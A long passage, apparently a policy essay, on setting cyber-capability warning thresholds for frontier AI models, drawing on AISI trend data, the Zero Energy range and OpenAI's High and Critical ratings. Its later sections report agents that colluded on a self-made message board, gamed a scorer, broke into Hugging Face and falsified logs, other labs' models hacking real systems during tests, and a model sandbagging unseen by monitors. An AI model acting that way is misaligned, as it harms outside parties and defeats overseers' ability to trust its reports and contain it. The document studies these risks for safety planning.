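Given these numbers, Anthropic's sixfold buffer looks small, because a single fivefold enhancement would leave a factor of only 1.2 for everything else. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16 months.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are shaky. They took their data from other people's papers, which tend to report the benchmarks where a method does best. Their measure also exaggerates modest improvements on tasks where extra training computation hardly helps. By one measure, training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to increasing its training computation more than 3,900-fold. Gains from different enhancements probably don't multiply, so two fivefold enhancements would likely give less than a 25-fold gain together. The method is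 more useful for showing that a margin is too small than for deciding how large it should be.

The allowance A is harder to estimate than D, because nobody can test a technique that doesn't exist yet. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast such gains for use in risk assessments and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork. A developer could instead compare each of its older models' scores at release with the best score anyone later got from that model.

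One part of A, the falling price of tokens, is more predictable. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If that gain is spread evenly over the 4.6 doublings in between, each doubling adds about five percentage points. When the price of tokens halves, the same money buys twice as many, so the attacker's success rate rises by about five points even without any new invention.

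The allowance can be smaller if the developer keeps control of the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company that monitors how customers use its model can notice a dangerous new technique and restrict access. It can't do that once someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them, so those cases need the full allowance.

### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can also go too far in eliciting a model's abilities. If they train it on thousands of expert solutions, they may create the skill they meant to measure, and any model that learns quickly would then cross the yellow line. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that the boundary between elicitation and training is blurred.

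Some experiments still suggest a rough distinction. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skills without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow area. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and needs no demonstrations, also often worked, but less reliably. When a handful of examples restores a skill across a wide area, the model very likely had it already. Wei and colleagues' self-training offers similar evidence, since all 33 examples came from the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that deliberately underperform without being trained to, so a method that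 succeeds on the locked models may not work on others.

The distinction between training a new skill into a model and eliciting one it already has matters less for setting a yellow line, because an attacker who can cheaply do the first ends up with the same tool as one who does the second. The effort put into a test should therefore match a realistic attacker's budget and access. Anthropic gave a similar reason for investing in elicitation, saying it wanted to simulate well-resourced attackers who get past its security and obtain the weights.

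"Realistic" covers a wide range of budgets and access. Wei and colleagues' attacker spends $36. Anthropic's first policy used 1% of training cost, which would be $500,000 for GPT-4, based on Davidson and colleagues' estimate of around $50 million for its training computation. A customer can write new prompts, build tools and pay for long runs, but usually has to get past refusals and filters. A thief with the weights can also retrain the model and remove the refusals. It would make sense to measure D separately for customers and thieves, and to use the customer's figure for the line that triggers misuse filters and the thief's for the line that triggers stronger security.

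Wei and colleagues suggest that testers keep raising the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has. Cost is a weak reason to stop earlier. In AISI's tests with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550, not counting staff time. But none of the ten models' scores had levelled off at that limit, so the testers would have had to continue to meet Wei and colleagues' standard.

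AISI and Irregular also propose finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. This suits a criminal who attacks many targets for profit, but it can badly understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time at $1 a run and 30% of the time at $10 a run. Each success costs an average of $20 at the smaller budget and $33 at the larger one, so an evaluator using this method would choose the smaller budget and report a 5% success rate. Someone who wants to get into one particular bank would willingly pay the extra $13 per success.

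Even with a generous budget, testers are at a disadvantage because they have weeks before a release, while the model's users have months or years after it. A developer can make up some of the difference by giving testers things ordinary customers don't get, such as a version that never refuses, permission to fine-tune it, and more tokens than most attackers would pay for. The result is then closer to an upper bound on what customers could do with the model, but it leaves much less margin for someone who steals the model, because they can do all of that too.

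## How fast cyber capability grows and how long safeguards take

Even a perfect test measures only the model tested, so the yellow line also has to allow for growth in hacking ability during the lead time. The size of that allowance depends on how quickly the ability grows and how many months the safeguards take. AISI has tracked the growth since 2023, but the evidence on how long safeguards take comes from scattered cases.

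### Measuring growth in hours of human work

AISI measures a model's cyber time horizon by giving it self-contained hacking tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model's estimated success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. To calculate how quickly horizons double, AISI fits an exponential curve to those of the best models of each period.

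AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an "estimated upper bound", so growth could already have been faster. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

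Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025) combined five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software engineering, a broader skill, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

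These studies agree much more closely on how fast the time horizon is growing than on how long it is. In June 2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. The two studies used different tasks, and Peters gave models only one attempt at each. A yellow line at "five-hour tasks" therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the set of tasks, the success rate and the token cap.

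AISI's 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April 2026, both performed well above the trend, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of faster growth. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap, so the test could hardly put an upper limit on its time horizon.

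The low token cap may also make growth look slower than it is. AISI found a 60% steeper trend with 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. In its previous ranges, the designers had arranged vulnerabilities into a route for the attacker. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

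Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the fictional company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate "forests", which are groups of Windows machines and accounts administered together. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the computers.

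The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator. AISI told them only the objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and infrastructure problems ended the twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this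 in its ranges before.

The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh told organisations to reassess their risk and said an analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

AISI and the NCSC disclosed several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without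 first breaking into the outer machines.

The lack of human defenders is probably the most serious limit. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that they scored almost the same on exercises in evading detection, at 52% and 51% respectively. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

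However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC did not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but someone would still have to respond in time.

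### Would a smooth trend have predicted it?

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it on its first use. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI had measured the trend itself, so its surprise is some evidence that the trend did not predict the result.

A rough calculation makes it less clear whether the models were ahead of trend. A model first completed The Last Ones, the earlier 20-hour range, in April 2026. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 42 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and 56 hours in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra followed. The models were therefore roughly on trend if Zero Energy would take an expert a working week or a little more, but far ahead if it would take months.

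Two things suggest that the Astra models were ahead. First, they solved Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts. Second, a network with no planted flaw can take an expert a very long time to break into, because the expert may have to invent a technique first. This also makes the human working time hard to estimate, and without an estimate nobody can place the range on the curve.

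Results went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success on every attempt with GPT-6 Astra, but the two models differed only modestly on Irregular's shorter exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. As with Google's simulated attacks, steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden jump in success on a long attack.

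The trend is therefore useful for estimating how much models may improve over the next few months, but not for predicting when a model will complete a particular range. AISI said in May that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any given threshold. A developer that sets its yellow line at the first completed attack may get no useful warning, because the next model might complete the attack every time. It would be safer to tie the line to individual steps of the attack, or to how far a model gets before it stalls.

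### What a developer can do in weeks

A developer that already has working misuse filters can strengthen them in about a month. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the cyber threshold above "High". By the September release, it had trained the model to resist misuse better and extended its monitoring across conversations. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve attack or defence when they came from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

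OpenAI took only a month because it was improving safeguards it had already built for earlier models. Anthropic's first level-3 safeguards took up to twenty months, although the company was in no hurry for much of that time. A model's release also doesn't show that its filters are good enough. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, though the effort required had risen steeply. For some kinds of harmful request, breaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as breaking another released six months earlier.

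Protecting the weights is harder to rush because measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response depend on hiring people and changing how staff work. Anthropic's twenty months included this work. A developer that starts only after an alarm is very unlikely to finish before the next model.

Once a company has a way to vet defenders, it can give them early access quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber as a limited preview only for security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to look for flaws in a few important programs, but much too short for everyone who uses those programs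 to install the fixes.

### What takes society months or years

Defenders with a strong model can find and fix flaws quickly. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several real ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

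Fixing a bug in the source code doesn't protect users until they install the new version. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix because some users are slow to update, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Firefox is easy to update compared with the control software of a water plant, which the operator may not be able to stop for an update.

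AI has made that delay more dangerous. An attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw it repairs, which used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers later did something similar with GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

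When defenders find more flaws, they also give attackers more fixes to study, and everyone else has to install updates faster. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days. The number of patches is also growing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

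Some systems cannot be patched at all. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. Replacing them means finding money, choosing a supplier and moving services without interrupting them, which can take years. The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) describes the backlog as "decades of technical debt".

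Governments and companies have said that time is short. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By November the NCSC was warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

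On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls on governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or money to act, and on AI companies to provide access, funding, training and hands-on help. The signatories did not say how long the window would last or ask AI companies to delay any model, although delay is the one measure that would lengthen the window.

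### How long a developer's safeguards buy time

A developer can restrict its own model while defenders catch up, but this works only until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as capable. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore limits how much time these restrictions can give defenders.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber capabilities to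 Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the lag is still shrinking, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models have a clear price advantage for an attacker. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

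Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the Five Eyes warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. That is probably right in the long run, but six months of restricted access still matters if defenders use the time. The blogger jyn credits Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar programme called Daybreak with getting many vulnerabilities fixed before open-weight models could find them. Open-weight models can also help defenders. According to Axios, the AI platform Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

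If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they would match GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra in May or June. The NCSC assumes a lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability in 2027.

Suppose patching the most exposed systems takes twelve months, the lag is six months, and the developer's filters and security hold throughout. Patching then has to begin six months before the closed model reaches the red line. If someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the filters, the lag no longer helps, and patching should have begun twelve months before the model reached the red line. A developer that publishes its own weights can't count on the lag either.

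### The price of lead time in doublings

A lead time of L months costs L ÷ d doublings, where d is the doubling time in months. In task length, the yellow line has to be lower than the red line by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d)

If the next test is two months away and safeguards take six months to build, the lead time is eight months. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of four in that time, so a red line at 20-hour tasks would require a yellow line at five-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every two months, it would grow by a factor of 16, and the yellow line would have to drop to tasks of 1 hour 15 minutes.

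| Doubling time | Factor for a 2-month lead time | Factor for 8 months | Factor for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2 | 16 | 64 |

These factors cover growth alone. The error bar and the elicitation shortfall come on top.

The spread in AISI's doubling times, from 4.1 to 5.0 months, makes little difference, since the growth factor over an eight-month lead time stays between 3.0 and 3.9. Whether the trend itself has changed matters far more. No published estimate is as short as two months, but the larger token budget suggests a doubling time of about three months, which would give a factor of more than six. After the surprises of April and December 2026, a developer would be unwise to plan with a doubling time longer than four months.

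Shortening the lead time helps most when growth is fast. A developer that tests monthly and keeps its filters nearly ready might need only two months, which is just one doubling even at the fastest rate in the table. Society can't shorten the time it needs for patching as easily. If capability doubles every two months and patching takes a year, a red line at 20-hour tasks would require a yellow line at about 19 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was already at 16 minutes. At that speed, there is no sensible level at which to start patching, so governments and companies have to do it without waiting for a model to cross a yellow line.

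## OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating and the break-ins during tests

OpenAI has two red lines for cyber, High and Critical, and no separate yellow line. As a precaution, it treats a model as over a line whenever it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. For this to work, the safeguards have to be ready before anyone knows whether the model needs them.

### Two red lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise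 and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. It must also protect the model's weights during development, and it must have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before using it at large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a standard for those safeguards, so the rule was to "halt further development" until it had one.

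The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results and can ask for deeper testing by experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. This promise partly serves as a yellow line, but it isn't tied to a number.

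### Planning for High before a model got there

OpenAI models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI still rated the newer model below High, but on 10 December it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

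The December announcement also described High a little differently from the framework, which refers to removing bottlenecks and automating attacks. Under the announcement, a model would qualify if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. Assistance is easier to achieve than automation, so this wording sets a lower red line if OpenAI meant it literally.

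OpenAI rated the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High as well. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was at the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

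### What it took to trip the alarm

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently enough to spread damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

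| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, on real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Whole attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The gap between the two models was small for such a consequential decision. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tested consistency on CVE-Bench by running 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between the models' scores of 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102.

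The cyber range separates the models only slightly better. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios that the older model had failed, and failed one that the older model had solved before OpenAI closed an unintended shortcut in it. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. OpenAI also had evidence from the transcripts that GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack in one scenario where earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied key technical details.

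OpenAI reasons that a model must excel on all three tests to be High, so failing any one of them rules High out. This would be sound if the tests were perfect. Suppose a model that is High has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It would pass all three only 73% of the time, and OpenAI would wrongly rule out High the other 27%. OpenAI treats a model that passes every test as High as a precaution, but takes no similar precaution with a model that narrowly fails one.

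Outside testing by Irregular supported OpenAI's uncertainty. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of Irregular's vulnerability exercises, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking, although the testers had equipped the models differently. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the longer challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

The safeguards took months to build. OpenAI trained the model to refuse destructive actions against other people's systems and monitored conversations in two stages. It also tracked risk by account, so repeated warning signs could lead to a human review. Logged-in users had access to the advanced hacking abilities by default, but anyone who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity. A false alarm under these rules does fairly little harm, since most defenders can keep working.

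### From High to Critical in six months

GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March 2026 and was, according to OpenAI, the first general-purpose model with the High cyber safeguards. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High too. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

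By then, OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for the High rating, its capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, because models could solve nearly everything in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes their replacements. On ExploitBench, where models write exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI warns that Astra's memory of known flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that.

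OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. It also solved 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most direct evidence came from experts who had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

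These results fit the Critical definition well on autonomy but less well on breadth, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. Irregular broadened the evidence with its FrontierCyber test, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra successfully attacked phones and cloud databases, among other targets, but solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue that Astra was still below the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading.

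High can be seen as a yellow line for Critical that gave six months' warning, from February to August, which was not enough time for OpenAI to finish updating its framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. The September system card uses the 2025 definition unchanged.

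OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A Critical model is supposed to have safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI was still adding them after the model existed, so it came close to missing that requirement. The pauses limited the exposure, but only from the day OpenAI recognised the problem.

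### Who has to prove what

With a numbered yellow line, a developer can carry on as normal until a score shows that a model has crossed it. If the rule is to act unless danger can be ruled out, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and any doubt counts against release without safeguards. This second rule is a better default when tests tend to underestimate models. In practice the two approaches are closer than they sound, because OpenAI still has to decide what evidence rules out danger. Its canary thresholds are also numbered lines, but they are unpublished, and the text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives no pass mark for any of the three tests.

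A bigger difference is that a yellow line triggers preparation, while OpenAI's canaries triggered the full High safeguards. The canaries gave no lead time, so OpenAI had to get it from its December decision to prepare as though every new model might be High. A developer that copied the canaries without this advance preparation would have to delay each model that tripped them.

OpenAI's precautionary rule handles saturated tests better than an alert that goes off for every model, as Google's did. When a test is too easy to rule out High capability, the rule keeps the safeguards on, and much of the work is already done because one model's safeguards can often be reused for the next. But a saturated High test can't show whether a model is nearing Critical, so the developer still needs harder tests and will face the same temptation to change the standard once a model meets it.

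Outsiders can easily compare a model's Cybench score with the Shanghai laboratory's 40% line, but it is much harder for them to check "cannot rule out", which is a judgement made inside the company. Most developers rely on such judgements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. The safeguards are also hard to check. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

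Outsiders have more reason to trust a High rating than a lower one, because a High rating costs the company money and restricts its product. A published pass mark would therefore help most for models that a company has rated below High.

Both approaches also depend on the model trying its best in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI observed this when it instructed the model, not in normal use, but the finding weakens any future claim that a low score rules out a dangerous skill.

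### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a message board they set up themselves. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

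Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

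OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They spent six days on site, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

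On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

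The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (*Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*), so no pre-release test would have caught it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was rated High rather than Critical. Astra was not involved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). This may be partly because scores for single agents leave out what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

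### Other companies' models did the same

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real. It found no attempt at concealment, unlike in OpenAI's case.

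Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's incident in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Four developers were affected in a few months, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

### Safeguards that have to come before the test

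Safety frameworks are usually written for a developer who tests a model, finds that it has crossed a line and then adds safeguards. Misuse filters can be added at that stage because nobody needs them until customers have access. But containment, meaning the isolation and monitoring that keep a model inside its test, needs to be in place before testing, because a model strong enough to break out may do so during the test that would reveal this ability.

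Testers are right to remove refusals, supply tools and allow long runs to elicit a model's capabilities, but these steps also make the model more dangerous during the test. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents were running without them. Testers who switch off a model's own safeguards need to replace them with barriers outside the model.

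The developer has to choose those barriers using the previous model's results. Let H be the last model's time horizon on a routine test, F the factor by which strong elicitation lengthens it, T the months until the next model's test and d the doubling time. The containment should then hold against attacks of length

H × F × 2^(T ÷ d)

If the last model scored three hours, full elicitation multiplies that by seven, scores double every four months, and the next test is two months away, the formula gives about 30 hours. A laboratory that looked only at the routine score would prepare for attacks a tenth as long. Even 30 hours may be too low, since the formula leaves out measurement error, sudden jumps and any gain from agents working together.

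The risk of a break-out depends on whether a model attempts one as well as whether it is capable of one. OpenAI built a simulated version of ExploitGym with tempting security systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of runs, and the more capable Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it would be a poor reason to relax containment, because OpenAI designed the test with the July incident in mind and good behaviour in it doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

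Containment can also make a test less accurate. The updated ExploitGym keeps models offline, and Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, so both tests may miss what an attacker with internet access could do. OpenAI allowed web access under human supervision in its expert-led assessments. That is a reasonable compromise for a few long runs, but no team could watch tens of thousands of agents that way.

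The line for containment can be very low because a false alarm does outsiders almost no harm. It doesn't block customers or slow defenders. The developer does need more computing, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount used to run the models it covers. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of the model's scores.

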